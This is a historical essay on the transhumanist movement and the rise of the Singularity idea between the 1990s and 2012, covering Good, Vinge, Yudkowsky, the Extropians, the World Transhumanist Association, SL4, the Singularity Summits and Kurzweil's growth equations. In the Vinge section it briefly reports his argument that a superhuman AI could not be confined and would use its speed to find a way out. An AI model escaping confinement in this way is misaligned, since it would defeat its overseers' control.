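# The Transhumanist Movement in the 2000s and the Technological Singularity

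## Transhumanism and the Singularity before 2000

Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to overcome limits of the human body and mind, including ageing. A small movement formed around this view in the late 1980s and the 1990s, much of it on email lists. In the 2000s the movement became closely linked with the Singularity, the expected transition brought about by greater-than-human intelligence. The two ideas have separate roots, and a person can hold either without the other, for example by wanting a far longer life without expecting machines to outthink people.

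According to *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005), the biologist Julian Huxley appears to have been the first to use the word "transhumanism", in 1957. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who helped to organise the movement, credits the first definition in the modern sense to Max More, a British philosopher living in California. More's 1990 definition refers to philosophies that guide people towards a posthuman condition. A posthuman is a possible future being whose abilities far exceed those of any present human. *Transhumanist Declaration* (Bostrom, 1998) gives a shorter formula for everyday use: "we can and should use technology to overcome our biological limitations". The word "can" makes a forecast and "should" makes a moral claim, and a critic could accept either without the other.

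### What transhumanists hoped for

Bostrom's *What Is Transhumanism?* (1998) listed ten prospects, including mood-altering drugs, space colonies and the extinction of intelligent life. Five hopes matter most for what came later.

- Radical life extension is the lengthening of healthy life by decades or without fixed limit. Gene therapy and other biological treatments would block the normal processes of ageing and keep the body repairing itself.
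- Cryonics is the preservation of the dead at very low temperature in the hope of later revival. Chemical activity stops in liquid nitrogen, so the body could wait until medicine can repair both the freezing damage and the cause of death.
- Molecular nanotechnology is manufacture to atomic precision. Machines called assemblers would position atoms one by one to build almost any chemically possible object, including more assemblers.
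- Uploading is the copying of a person's mind from the brain to a computer. A scan would record the brain's network of neurons, and a computer would then run a simulation of that network.
- Enhanced intelligence could come from drugs, genetic changes or direct links between brains and computers. Superintelligence goes further: an artificial intelligence that outclasses the best human brains in practically every field.

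None of this was close to being achieved. Bostrom conceded that nothing had yet proved better at extending life than eating fewer calories. Two early cryonics organisations had gone bankrupt and let their frozen clients thaw. Bostrom still thought that a 5 or 10 per cent chance of revival could make a cryonics contract rational for people who could afford one.

Bostrom thought that reviving a cryonics patient would require nanotechnology, that uploading probably would too, and that stopping ageing might. The engineer Eric Drexler had made the case for assemblers in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, later called non-biological assemblers impossible. Bostrom replied that no published critique had found a significant flaw in Drexler's reasoning, though he acknowledged that this did not settle how hard assemblers would be to build. Overall, he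 forecast that several of the ten prospects, or equally profound changes, would become feasible within about seventy years.

### From Good's machine to Vinge's Singularity

The central argument for the Singularity is older than the transhumanist movement. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of even the cleverest person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can. The better machine could do the same again, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

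This brief version of the argument has a gap. A machine that can design a better machine may design one that is only slightly better, and if each round is harder than the last, progress could slow to a halt. Good was confident nonetheless. He believed human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and he thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, though nobody did.

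Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer at San Diego State University, gave the idea its lasting name. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) told a NASA-sponsored symposium that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly after. He said he would be surprised if such intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030. By a colleague's account, the mathematician John von Neumann had already used the word in the 1950s, when he spoke of ever-faster progress approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind, whereas he himself considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity. Without it, he believed, there would only be a glut of technical riches.

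Vinge saw four routes to superhuman intelligence. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks, together with their users, might wake up as a single entity. Links between people and computers might become so close that the users would count as superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect. Only the first route is artificial intelligence in the usual sense. The first three all depend on better hardware, and Vinge based his predicted dates on the steady improvement of hardware up to then.

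He used an analogy to explain why he expected a break with the past. Animals adapt no faster than natural selection works, but humans can solve many problems thousands of times faster by running "what if" experiments in their heads. Minds that ran such experiments at much higher speeds would differ from humans as much as humans differ from the lower animals.

Vinge devoted much of the essay to the human routes, which he called intelligence amplification. He thought these were very likely easier than pure AI, since evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a mind. Many of his suggestions were everyday ones, such as chess tournaments open to teams of people and computers, better software for groups, and network access away from the desk. He thought the Internet was moving fastest and might bring about the Singularity first. He treated human enhancement as one route to the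 Singularity rather than a rival to it, which helps explain why transhumanists took to the idea.

Vinge had hoped to find that intelligence amplification was safer than building artificial intelligence, but he admitted that he could not. Enhanced individuals might form "a rather sinister elite", and a mind built from nothing might turn out kinder than one shaped by millions of years of deadly competition. He also saw no way to stop or contain superhuman intelligence. Every advance in automation brings an economic or military advantage, he argued, so a ban would only ensure that someone else got there first. He thought confinement would fail too, and asked readers to imagine being held by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do, which would give them years of their own time to find a way out.

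Vinge described what would happen if the Singularity never came. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, the hardware of 1993 might fall short of the brain by as much as ten orders of magnitude. Hardware progress would then begin to level off in the early 2000s, and nothing would ever "wake up".

### Three senses of one word

By the end of the 1990s, people were using "Singularity" to mean several different things. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a regular on the movement's email lists who helped found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, later made the clearest attempt to sort them out. In a 2007 essay for the blog of the institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he separated three schools and gave each a modest core claim and a strong one.

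| Sense | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates he named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming | Progress follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so forecasters can date new technologies fairly precisely | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart and, with a question mark, Alvin Toffler |
| Limit to prediction ("event horizon") | Minds better than human ones will make a future different in kind | Predicting a smarter mind takes a mind as smart, so the future beyond that point is absolutely unpredictable | Vernor Vinge |
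| Intelligence explosion | Minds that can improve minds create a feedback loop | The loop runs away and soon produces superintelligence | I. J. Good, Yudkowsky himself |

The strong form of the third claim fills the gap in Good's argument by assuming that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. Yudkowsky compared this process to a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement leads to *k* others, the total, counting the first, is 1 + *k* + *k*² + …. When *k* is below 1, the total approaches 1/(1 − *k*), so a *k* of one half gives two improvements in all. When *k* is above 1, the total grows until it reaches a physical limit. Whether intelligence works this way is an empirical question that the analogy does not answer.

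The three core claims support one another, but the strong claims conflict. For example, a forecaster might extend Moore's law, the rule of thumb that computing power doubles every eighteen months to two years, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to 2099. That forecaster would be predicting what the second school calls unpredictable, and assuming that progress keeps its old pace after faster minds take over, which the third school denies.

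Yudkowsky was a party to the dispute, and his categories separate ideas that overlapped in practice. Vinge's 1993 essay contains all three: dates drawn from a hardware trend, a runaway in which intelligent entities create still more intelligent ones, and an "opaque wall" across the future that science-fiction writers had run into. In September 1998 the economist Robin Hanson set up a debate, described by Hanson (1998), in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen of the 34 people he invited commented, and a two-week open discussion followed on the Extropians' email list. There Vinge (1998), in *Singularity*, reduced his position to two points: superhuman intelligence was plausible within some years, and the progress it brought would be "qualitatively less understandable" than earlier advances. The second point is much weaker than the strong claim that the future would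 be "unknowable".

Bostrom also took part in the debate, and Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013) reprinted his comment with others. He took seriously the prospect that superintelligence would transform the world in a very short time, but he doubted that the result would be unpredictable. He thought it unfortunate that some people had made unpredictability part of the definition of the Singularity. He argued that a superintelligence would have great power to make the world fit its values, and that its makers should be able to influence those values. Anyone who knew the values would then know a good deal about the outcome. He also pointed out that if nothing could be known about life after the Singularity, nobody would have a reason to try to make it go well. The people later called Singularitarians, who think the Singularity likely and work to bring it about or make it go well, therefore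 have to assume that something can be known about what follows it.

### The Extropians and the World Transhumanist Association

Two transhumanist organisations existed by 2000. The older, the Extropy Institute, grew out of *Extropy*, a magazine that More and his friend Tom Morrow started in 1988 with a first issue of 50 copies, according to *The Extropian Creed*, an essay by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. "Extropy" was meant as the opposite of entropy. An email list followed in 1991, the institute in 1992 and the first conference in 1994. Bostrom considers the list perhaps the most important of these. Many people first encountered transhumanist ideas there in the mid-1990s, and most Extropians never met another in person.

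The Extropians' politics were libertarian. In *The Extropian Principles*, More (1996) made "spontaneous order" one of five principles and identified it with the free market. He described society as evolving away from "tribalism, feudalism, authoritarianism, and democracy" towards a system of autonomous agents coordinated by the market. The Extropians' tone was exuberant. They refused to whine, delighted in future shock, and used the slogan "Forward! Upward! Outward!"

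Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association (WTA) in early 1998. In *Announcement*, the message that made it public, Bostrom (1998) said the WTA aimed to make transhumanism a mainstream academic discipline, and promised to raise awareness of the risks of new technologies as well as the benefits. Membership was free, and the WTA had a scholarly journal. Its founders wanted it to welcome transhumanists of all political views and to avoid the cult-like air that some critics had noticed in earlier groups.

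In February 1999, *The FAQ is completed!* (Bostrom, 1999) presented a document of more than 15,000 words, with contributions from at least fifty people, that answered common questions about transhumanism. Many of the questions were objections, and Bostrom advised members to adopt any good point an opponent made. One objection was that only the rich would benefit. The answer, quoted in *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0* (Hughes, 2002), was that a society unhappy with the resulting inequality could tax and redistribute, and even pay for genetic enhancement through social security. No Extropian manifesto of the time would have proposed this. Supporters of enhancement who want it publicly regulated and equally shared later took the name technoprogressives.

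The sociologist James Hughes wrote that the Extropians generally dismissed any talk of catastrophe, but he was a rival who became the WTA's secretary in 2001. More's own text does favour "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies", though it gives the dangers little space. The Transhumanist Declaration, which the WTA's founders wrote in 1998, gives them more. It says that it would be tragic to lose the benefits of technology through needless prohibitions, and also tragic if intelligent life went extinct through some disaster or war. Bostrom later focused on the second worry, which he called existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's potential.

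The two camps had many members in common. *The Transhumanist Declaration* (Baily, Sandberg and colleagues, 1998) lists More, Morrow and the artist Natasha Vita-More among its authors. In October 1998, More announced in *Extropian Principles 3.0* (More, 1998) that he had replaced "Spontaneous Order" with "Open Society", a principle that leaves room for more than one kind of politics. But in a poll of the Extropians' list in early 2002, which Hughes reports, 56 per cent of respondents still called themselves libertarians or anarchists.

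Neither organisation had adopted the Singularity as one of its beliefs. In 1996 More wrote that accelerating progress was leading to the Singularity "in the eyes of some of us", and in the same sentence he defined it as a horizon beyond which nobody can accurately foresee life, combining two of the three senses of the term. In 1998 Bostrom put superintelligent machines first among his ten prospects but gave the Singularity no separate entry.

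## How the Singularity moved to the centre, 2000 to 2012

At the end of 1999 the Singularity was one transhumanist interest among many. *TransVision 2000 mailing list* (den Otter, 1999), which announced the next yearly meeting of mainly European transhumanists, listed ten possible topics. The Singularity came seventh, after food supplements and uploading and just before genetic engineering. The order may mean nothing, but readers of the notice had little reason to expect that the Singularity would soon have its own institute, yearly conference and "university" on a NASA site.

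### From believer to activist

Mark Plus, an Extropian, coined the word "Singularitarian" in 1991 for someone who believes in the concept of a Singularity. He did little with it. Yudkowsky, who wanted to build a movement, later asked if he could have the word, and Plus agreed.

The movement began as an email list. In April 1999, *LIST: Singularitarians* (Yudkowsky, 1999) invited people who wanted to bring about the Singularity "as fast as possible". Yudkowsky called the Extropians' list the new list's parent. People complained that members of the older list rarely discussed what to do now, that nobody on it had the resources to do much, and that too many of the posts were poor. To fix this, he approved each new member himself. He ruled out discussion of ethics, philosophy and whether a given future was desirable, and sent anyone who wanted to debate them back to the Extropians. He wrote that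 Singularitarians had more brains than money, so he would relax his standards for "any random millionaire" who might be interested.

*The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) then redefined a Singularitarian as someone who thinks it desirable to create greater-than-human intelligence through technology, and who works to that end. Believing that a Singularity was possible, or even probable, was no longer enough. Yudkowsky gave rough scores for how fully a person meets the new requirement to work towards this goal: 25 per cent for helping when a chance comes up, 50 per cent for looking for chances, and 80 per cent for planning and creating them.

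Yudkowsky included activism among the four principles that defined a Singularitarian. Another was that the Singularity concerns greater-than-human intelligence, although he let people disagree about almost everything else, including how large the change would be. The other two were meant to exclude certain people. "Ultratechnology" meant that the Singularity is a natural event that people bring about with machines. Religious believers could join, but had to keep their beliefs out of the engineering. "Globalism" meant that a Singularitarian must be willing to share the fate of the rest of humanity. Someone who hoped to become the first upload and leave everyone else behind might cause a Singularity without being a Singularitarian. This principle ruled out seeking a private Singularity, but did not require altruism. Yudkowsky expected people to try to hijack the idea if the movement went public.

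The *Principles* are dated 1 January 2000, but Yudkowsky revised them until April 2001, and some passages were clearly written after the earlier date. In one of these he recalled once being sure that a superintelligence would be highly ethical, and said that Friendly AI had made things more complicated. Friendly AI is the Singularity Institute's term for a self-improving AI whose goals stay beneficial to humans. Yudkowsky had wanted the Singularity to come quickly in 1999, but by 2001 he also had to worry about what kind of Singularity it would be.

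Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote *The Plan to Singularity* (2000), which he believed was the first attempt to sketch a complete path to the Singularity. He said he intended to spend his life making it real. He later added a note that much of the plan had become obsolete with the creation of the Singularity Institute in July 2000. Brian and Sabine Atkins provided the institute's first funding, and Yudkowsky became its research fellow. That September, a member of the Extropians' list joked that believers in the Singularity should call themselves "Eliezerarians". Yudkowsky told him to wash his mouth out with soap. "This is not a cult", he wrote, and he denied having authority over any other Singularitarian.

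The word "singularitarian" caught on quickly among transhumanists. In December 2001, More (2001) circulated an update of the Extropian lexicon, a list of the movement's coinages that dated back about ten years. He had not yet added the word, but he named it as one of the "obvious" omissions. His old-fashioned entry for the Singularity described a point or short period when human-guided evolution speeds up enormously, powered by nanotechnology, neuroscience, AI and perhaps uploading, so that nobody can reliably conceive what comes after. That covers accelerating change and the limit to prediction, but not the intelligence explosion, the sense that interested Yudkowsky.

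Singularitarians at first recruited people who already knew transhumanist ideas, not the general public. Worley wrote *Singularitarian FAQ 1.0 (1.16)* for these readers and sent everyone else to the Transhumanist FAQ first.

### SL4 and the shock levels

Yudkowsky's best-known list was SL4, short for "Shock Level 4". In its first weeks, members were already arguing about technology's dangers as well as its promise. On 12 March 2000, one member posted a newspaper report about Bill Joy, the co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, who had warned that new technologies might cause "something like extinction" for humankind within two generations. Greg A (2000), who ran a technology company, replied that people should use automation to extend their control of the universe, but restrain its growth enough to preserve their "essential humanity".

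The name came from a scale that Yudkowsky had published in 1999. It sorts people by the most extreme technology they can contemplate calmly.

| Level | Ideas a person can take in stride | Typical holder, according to Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| SL0 | Technology in everyday use | The average person |
| SL1 | Virtual reality, living to a hundred | Readers of *Wired* magazine |
| SL2 | Medical immortality, major genetic engineering | Science-fiction fans |
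| SL3 | Nanotechnology, human-level AI, uploading | Extropians and other transhumanists |
| SL4 | The Singularity and minds far beyond the human | Singularitarians |

Nearly all the transhumanist hopes of the 1990s appear on this scale, with the Singularity above them all. The defeat of ageing, which many transhumanists considered their main goal, is two levels below the Singularity.

A higher level on the scale was not meant to be a better one. The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation that Drexler had co-founded, publicised the scale and suggested that a reader has probably found the right level when lower ones seem boring and higher ones look flaky. In its notice, *Yudkowsky's scale of future shock levels*, the institute added that it did not endorse any level as "correct". But in October 2000 Yudkowsky complained that nearly everybody was using the levels to describe what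 fascinated people, when he had meant to measure what no longer shocked them. Years later, in *Shock levels are point estimates*, a discussion on LessWrong, a former Singularitarian returned to the original meaning, writing that he could talk comfortably about any scenario, however wild, without believing that it would happen. He also thought that people at a high level tend to see any step upwards by someone else as a step towards the truth. If he was right, people treated the scale as a ranking, whatever Yudkowsky intended, and those who cared mostly about living longer ranked lower.

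SL4 also had tighter rules than the Extropians' list. *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST* (Yudkowsky, 2002), which announced SL4's first live chat in February 2002, described SL4 as a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" one, where members preferred advanced topics to going over the basics again. Newcomers could therefore find the basic case for the Singularity treated as settled. SL4 was still on friendly terms with the older Extropy Institute, which lent its server for the chat.

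### Websites, conferences and the end of the Extropy Institute

These lists reached small numbers of committed people. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and entrepreneur, reached a much larger audience with KurzweilAI.net, which he launched in 2001. The site combined science news with essays by Kurzweil and others, and had separate sections on the Singularity, nanotechnology and living forever. Readers who came for news about computers or medicine could also learn about Kurzweil's version of the Singularity, which is based on accelerating change.

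Betterhumans, a Canadian site of the early 2000s, presented transhumanism to the public without requiring readers to accept any form of the Singularity. It ran news and opinion about genetics, ageing and human enhancement, including a column by James Hughes of the WTA. Its writers mostly treated better bodies and longer lives as matters of medicine and politics.

The futurist John Smart's Acceleration Studies Foundation held the Accelerating Change conferences at Stanford University from 2003 to 2005, which covered technology forecasting, business and virtual worlds. The theme of the 2005 conference was artificial intelligence and intelligence amplification, the two routes to superhuman intelligence that Vinge had compared in 1993.

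The Singularity Institute changed under Tyler Emerson, its executive director from 2004 to 2009. According to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, it moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in those years, started the Singularity Summit, and won the support of Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal. Thiel was the kind of millionaire backer Yudkowsky had looked for in 1999.

In 2006 the Extropy Institute's board closed the institute, saying it had largely completed its mission. Its email list continued, but the movement had lost its oldest organisation. The Singularity Institute held its first Summit the same year, and Max More, the Extropians' founder, spoke there.

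### Who spoke at the Singularity Summits

The Singularity Institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), founded the Singularity Summit with Kurzweil and Thiel, and the first one took place at Stanford in 2006. Bailey (2007), in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, put attendance at the second at about 600. MIRI's own record, *Singularity Summit*, reports a regular audience of more than 800 and lists the talks for all seven years. The LessWrong index *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links* lists the same speakers up to 2011, except for one name missing in 2010.

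The table below counts each named speaker once per year, under their main field. "AI" includes robotics and the institute's staff. "Life extension" means people who spoke about ageing, regeneration, resuscitation or immortality and did not work mainly in AI. "Other" includes philosophers, economists, neuroscientists, writers and futurists. Critics are people from outside the movement who had disputed its central claims or who gave talks whose titles challenged those claims. Each critic is also counted in one of the other columns. The last column excludes opening remarks.

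| Summit | Speakers | AI | Life extension | Business | Other | Outside critics | Titles containing "Singularity" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006, Stanford | 14 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 2 (McKibben, Hofstadter) | 5 |
| 2007, San Francisco | 20 | 12 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 1 (Brooks) | 6 |
| 2008, San Jose | 17 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 1 (Horgan) | 3 |
| 2009, New York | 27 | 9 | 2 | 3 | 13 | 0 | 5 |
| 2010, San Francisco | 20 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 11 | 1 (Bray) | 0 |
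| 2011, New York | 25 | 7 | 3 | 4 | 11 | 1 (Cowen) | 1 |
| 2012, San Francisco | 18 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 11 | 1 (Mitchell) | 1 |

Many speakers would fit in more than one column. Stephen Wolfram, for example, is a physicist who runs a software company, and he counts here under "other". Differences of one or two therefore mean little, but some changes are larger.

The first Summit was largely a gathering of the old movement. Bostrom, More, Drexler and Smart all spoke, as did Christine Peterson, who had co-founded the Foresight Institute with Drexler. Of these five, only Peterson appeared again, in 2007. That year the programme turned to artificial intelligence, and 12 of the 20 speakers came from that field. They included Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, neither of whom came from transhumanism. Yudkowsky presented his three schools of thought about the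 Singularity at the 2007 Summit.

AI researchers never had a majority again, and by 2012 they made up fewer than a quarter of the speakers. Their places went mainly to people in the "other" column. The 2010 programme included many talks on biology and neuroscience, covering brain–machine interfaces, animal intelligence and a mouse that regenerates tissue. The 2012 speakers included the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Steven Pinker and the animal scientist Temple Grandin. Nineteen talks in the first four years had "Singularity" in their titles, compared with two in the last three. The Singularity Summit had become more like a general festival of science and the future.

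None of the titles from the first three Summits mentions ageing or longer life. At the 2009 Summit, Aubrey de Grey, the best-known campaigner against ageing, compared the Singularity with the "Methuselarity", his name for the point at which medicine starts to outrun ageing. A year later Goertzel spoke on using AI against ageing, and in 2011 Dmitry Itskov presented a Russian project called "Immortality 2045". Campaigners for longer life had their own meetings, so they did not depend on the Summit. But some who came to it explained their work in relation to the Singularity, which in 1999 had been one item on their shared list.

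Kurzweil, the leading advocate of accelerating change, was the only person to take part in all seven Summits. Yudkowsky, whose institute ran the event, took part in five, missing 2008 and 2012. Someone who attended every year would have heard more from Kurzweil about accelerating change than from Yudkowsky about the intelligence explosion.

There were few outside critics, with at most one a year after 2006 and none in 2009. Their objections varied widely. Bill McKibben, an environmental writer, opposed the whole project of enhancement. The science journalist John Horgan debated Kurzweil. The economist Tyler Cowen spoke on "the great stagnation", his thesis that innovation has slowed, which directly challenges the idea of accelerating change. Dennis Bray, a biologist, spoke about what cells can do that robots cannot, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell spoke about AI and the "barrier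 of meaning".

Three days before the first Summit, Hibbard (2006), in *the Singularity Summit and regulation of AI*, complained that no speaker seemed likely to argue for government regulation of intelligent machines. McKibben wanted to ban the new technologies, and Kurzweil doubted that any technical strategy could hold back a greater intelligence. Hibbard wanted someone to argue for a position between theirs, linked to a public movement like those for consumer safety and the environment. He was puzzled that Hughes was not on the programme. Hughes did speak the following year, but he was one of twenty speakers.

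### Blogs, a magazine and a university

While the Summits grew broader, Yudkowsky turned to writing about errors in human reasoning. From late 2006 he and Robin Hanson, the economist who had organised the 1998 debate on Vinge, wrote for the blog *Overcoming Bias*. In 2009 Yudkowsky's posts became the first content of LessWrong, a community site on the same theme. Neither site was officially about the Singularity, but Yudkowsky hoped that people who learned to reason better would also see the case for making AI safe. The institute found recruits and donors among LessWrong's readers.

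Many of LessWrong's early users came from the Extropians' list and SL4. In *everything-list and the Singularity*, the founder of everything-list, which discussed the idea that all possible universes exist, told members that he now spent most of his online discussion time at LessWrong. He had noticed a strong correlation between interest in his list's subject and interest in the Singularity. He also wrote that Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford sponsored LessWrong and that Yudkowsky effectively "owned" it. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had both been active on the transhumanist lists of the 1990s, but a newcomer to LessWrong could spend months on probability and decision theory before meeting the word "transhumanism".

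The WTA also tried to reach a wider public. In 2008 it launched *h+*, a glossy magazine edited by R. U. Sirius, a former editor of the cyberculture magazine *Mondo 2000*. The WTA soon renamed itself Humanity+. The magazine covered life extension, brain implants, robots and the Singularity together, much as the TransVision notice had done in 1999.

Singularity University opened in 2009 at NASA's Ames Research Center in Silicon Valley. Its founders were Kurzweil and Peter Diamandis, the head of the X Prize Foundation, who had spoken at the 2008 Summit. Google was among its backers. It gave no degrees, but offered a summer programme and shorter courses for executives, who could pay tens of thousands of dollars to hear about fast-moving technologies and meet investors. It taught accelerating change as a matter for business and for problems such as poverty and disease, and a student could complete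 a course without learning why some people thought a self-improving AI might be dangerous.

The Singularity Institute, later renamed MIRI, reported in its *September 2012 Newsletter* that its researchers had more peer-reviewed papers forthcoming that year than in all earlier years combined. The newsletter, sent shortly before the last Singularity Summit that the institute organised alone, also described a study of AI forecasts. More than a third of the forecasters put AI 16 to 25 years away, regardless of their age, which casts doubt on attempts to date the Singularity. Stuart Armstrong spoke on the same subject at the Summit.

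In December 2012 the Singularity Institute sold its name, its web domain and the Summit to Singularity University, and in January 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The people most worried about an intelligence explosion thus gave up the word "Singularity" to people who taught accelerating change. Yudkowsky came to think the word had picked up too many unsavoury associations to be useful.

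### Why the Singularity, and why then

*Timeline of transhumanism* links the movement's growth in the 2000s to the spread of the Internet, which let transhumanists find one another on forums and lists. The Internet surely contributed to that growth, but cryonicists and life extensionists had it too, so it cannot explain why the Singularity gained more than their causes did.

A better explanation starts from the argument itself. If someone builds a mind much smarter than any human, and that mind wants to help, it could cure ageing, work out uploading and design the assemblers that Drexler imagined. Transhumanists could ask it for everything else they wanted too. In the *Principles*, under the heading "Apotheosis", Yudkowsky held out the prospect of endless life and endless growth for every human being. He also argued that people who expected the Singularity to bring only very fast economic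 growth and an end to poverty should divide their efforts in about the same way as people who expected the whole planet to become a computer.

This reasoning would persuade only someone who also believed that such a mind could arrive fairly soon, that people could make it helpful, and that work done now would make a difference. Anyone who doubted one of these had good reason to carry on with medicine or cryonics. The argument's appeal also does not easily explain the timing. Good had published the core of the argument in 1965 and Vinge had popularised it in 1993, yet it was still one topic among many in 1999. By 2006 the argument was not much stronger, but its supporters had a paid staff, a rich donor and a conference at Stanford. The argument's appeal explains why a few people devoted their lives to the Singularity around 2000, but it explains less well why several hundred people a year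 bought conference tickets.

In 2012, Hughes offered a different explanation. He argued that the WTA had sought respectability by connecting transhumanism to mainstream science and ethics, and in doing so had given up the dramatic message of total transformation that had excited the Extropians. In his account, the Singularitarians, whom he called a "millennialist spinoff sect", then took up that message and outflanked the WTA. Hughes was describing his own side's defeat, since he had been a leader of the WTA and his allies had lost ground in its 2009 board election.

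Hughes's account fits the later years better than the beginning. The Singularitarian list split in 1999 from the Extropians, who had not toned down their drama. Yudkowsky complained that they talked too much about a spectacular future and did too little about it. The WTA was then barely a year old. By 2006, the Extropy Institute was closing and the WTA was busy with ethics and public policy, so there may well have been a gap of the kind Hughes describes. But the Singularity Institute did not fill it by being wilder than the WTA. It went to Stanford and invited Google's director of research, and the Summit's organisers attracted respectable people at least as well as the WTA did.

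Hughes also cited survey evidence that only a minority of transhumanists shared most Singularitarians' expectation of a Singularity by 2050. The speaker lists do not measure what members believed, so the Singularity could take over the movement's best-known event while most members remained unconvinced.

Apolline Taillandier, a historian of political thought, has studied the same movement's ideas about who or what makes the future happen. In *"Staring into the Singularity" and Other Posthuman Tales* (2021), she looked at projects for cryonics, nanotechnology and artificial superintelligence in mainly American sources from the 1960s onwards. She found three posthuman futures, which she calls Promethean, spontaneous and scalar. She ties them to three liberal ideas of how people shape history: the unlimited liberty of individuals who remake themselves with technology, the market's power to order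 knowledge that no single person has, and the rational adding up of individual interests over the long term. She considers these ideas partly in conflict, even though all three lead to a grand cosmic destiny.

The spontaneous future corresponds to the Extropians' old principle of "spontaneous order". The scalar future comes closest to Bostrom's concern with existential risk and to the institute's later work. Taillandier's categories sort ideas that existed side by side for decades, so they do not by themselves explain why one gained ground after 2000. They may help explain why its supporters did so much organising. Someone who signs up for cryonics needs a contract and a tank of liquid nitrogen, and someone who trusts the market to deliver the future has little need to organise. But someone who thinks the interests of everyone who will ever live depend on how one machine turns out has a reason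 to found an institute, seek a wealthy donor and hold a conference every year.

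## Kurzweil's view: progress accelerates on a predictable curve

Ray Kurzweil came to the idea of the Singularity through business. In the 1970s he founded a company that made machines to read printed text aloud, and he noticed that most inventions fail because the timing is wrong, not because they don't work. He began to plot how fast electronics, memory and communications were improving, so that he could design products around components that did not exist yet. He later extended the same curves decades into the future.

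Kurzweil set out this theory in an essay, *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), and expanded it into a book, *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). It became the best-known version of the Singularity. Kurzweil used the term in the sense of accelerating change, to mean a future period in which technology changes so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly. Like I. J. Good, he expected machines to redesign themselves ever faster, but he treated this intelligence explosion as a later stretch of the same curve. He did not accept that the future beyond the Singularity is unknowable.

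### Better tools make better tools

Kurzweil's theory starts from a feedback loop in which each generation of tools shortens the work of building the next. The first computer designers drew their circuits with pen on paper, while their successors used computers to design far more complex machines in days. If this pattern holds, progress is exponential. Kurzweil argued that people miss this because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks like a straight line, so they expect progress to continue at the same rate.

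The human genome was Kurzweil's best example. Around 1990, scientists had spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of it, and critics thought finishing in fifteen years was hopeless. The project finished slightly early. If output doubles every year from that starting point, the whole genome takes less than fourteen years.

Kurzweil plotted how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy on 49 machines, starting with those used in the 1890 US census. This number doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by 2000. The machines used five successive technologies: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only integrated circuits, and he expected it to end by 2019.

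An obvious objection is that exponential growth stops, as when rabbits in a new country multiply until the food runs out. Kurzweil agreed that each individual technology follows an S-curve, with slow growth, then fast growth, then a plateau. But he replied that when one technology nears its limit, engineers have a reason to develop another, and the chain of S-curves makes a continuing exponential. He thought computing would not approach the physical limits of matter and energy in this century. Computing had already moved successfully to a new technology four times, which is decent evidence that it would manage a fifth. But many technologies have reached a plateau without a successor (airliners are no faster now than they were in the 1960s), so computing's record is much weaker evidence for his wider claim that the law covers "all of technology".

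### The equations

In the appendix to the 2005 book, Kurzweil derived the curve from two assumptions. Let *V* be the computing power that a dollar buys, *W* the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and *t* time. Computing power is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge grows in proportion to computing power:

*V* = *c*₁*W*  and  d*W*/d*t* = *c*₂*V*

Together these give d*W*/d*t* = *c*₁*c*₂*W*, and the solution is *W* = *W*₀ exp(*c*₁*c*₂*t*). This is ordinary exponential growth, with a fixed doubling time.

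But his data showed the doubling time getting shorter. To explain that, he added spending on computing, *N*, which grows exponentially as the industry gets richer: *N* = *c*₃ exp(*c*₄*t*). If knowledge grows in proportion to *N* times *V*, the solution becomes

*W* = *W*₀ exp[(*c*₁*c*₂*c*₃/*c*₄) exp(*c*₄*t*)]

Kurzweil called this a double exponential, because the exponent itself grows exponentially. (The formula he printed in 2001 under the same name was a slip. It reduces to an exponent that grows with the square of time, which is much slower.)

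The result depends heavily on the assumption that knowledge grows in strict proportion to computing power. If discoveries get harder, so that knowledge grows at a rate proportional only to the square root of what people already know, *W* rises roughly as *t*² and there is no explosion. If the rate is proportional to *W*², or to any other power of *W* above the first, *W* becomes infinite at a finite date. Kurzweil considered that case but rejected it because matter and energy are finite. The equations therefore show that his curve is possible, but the argument that progress follows it depends on the data.

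### Twenty thousand years of progress

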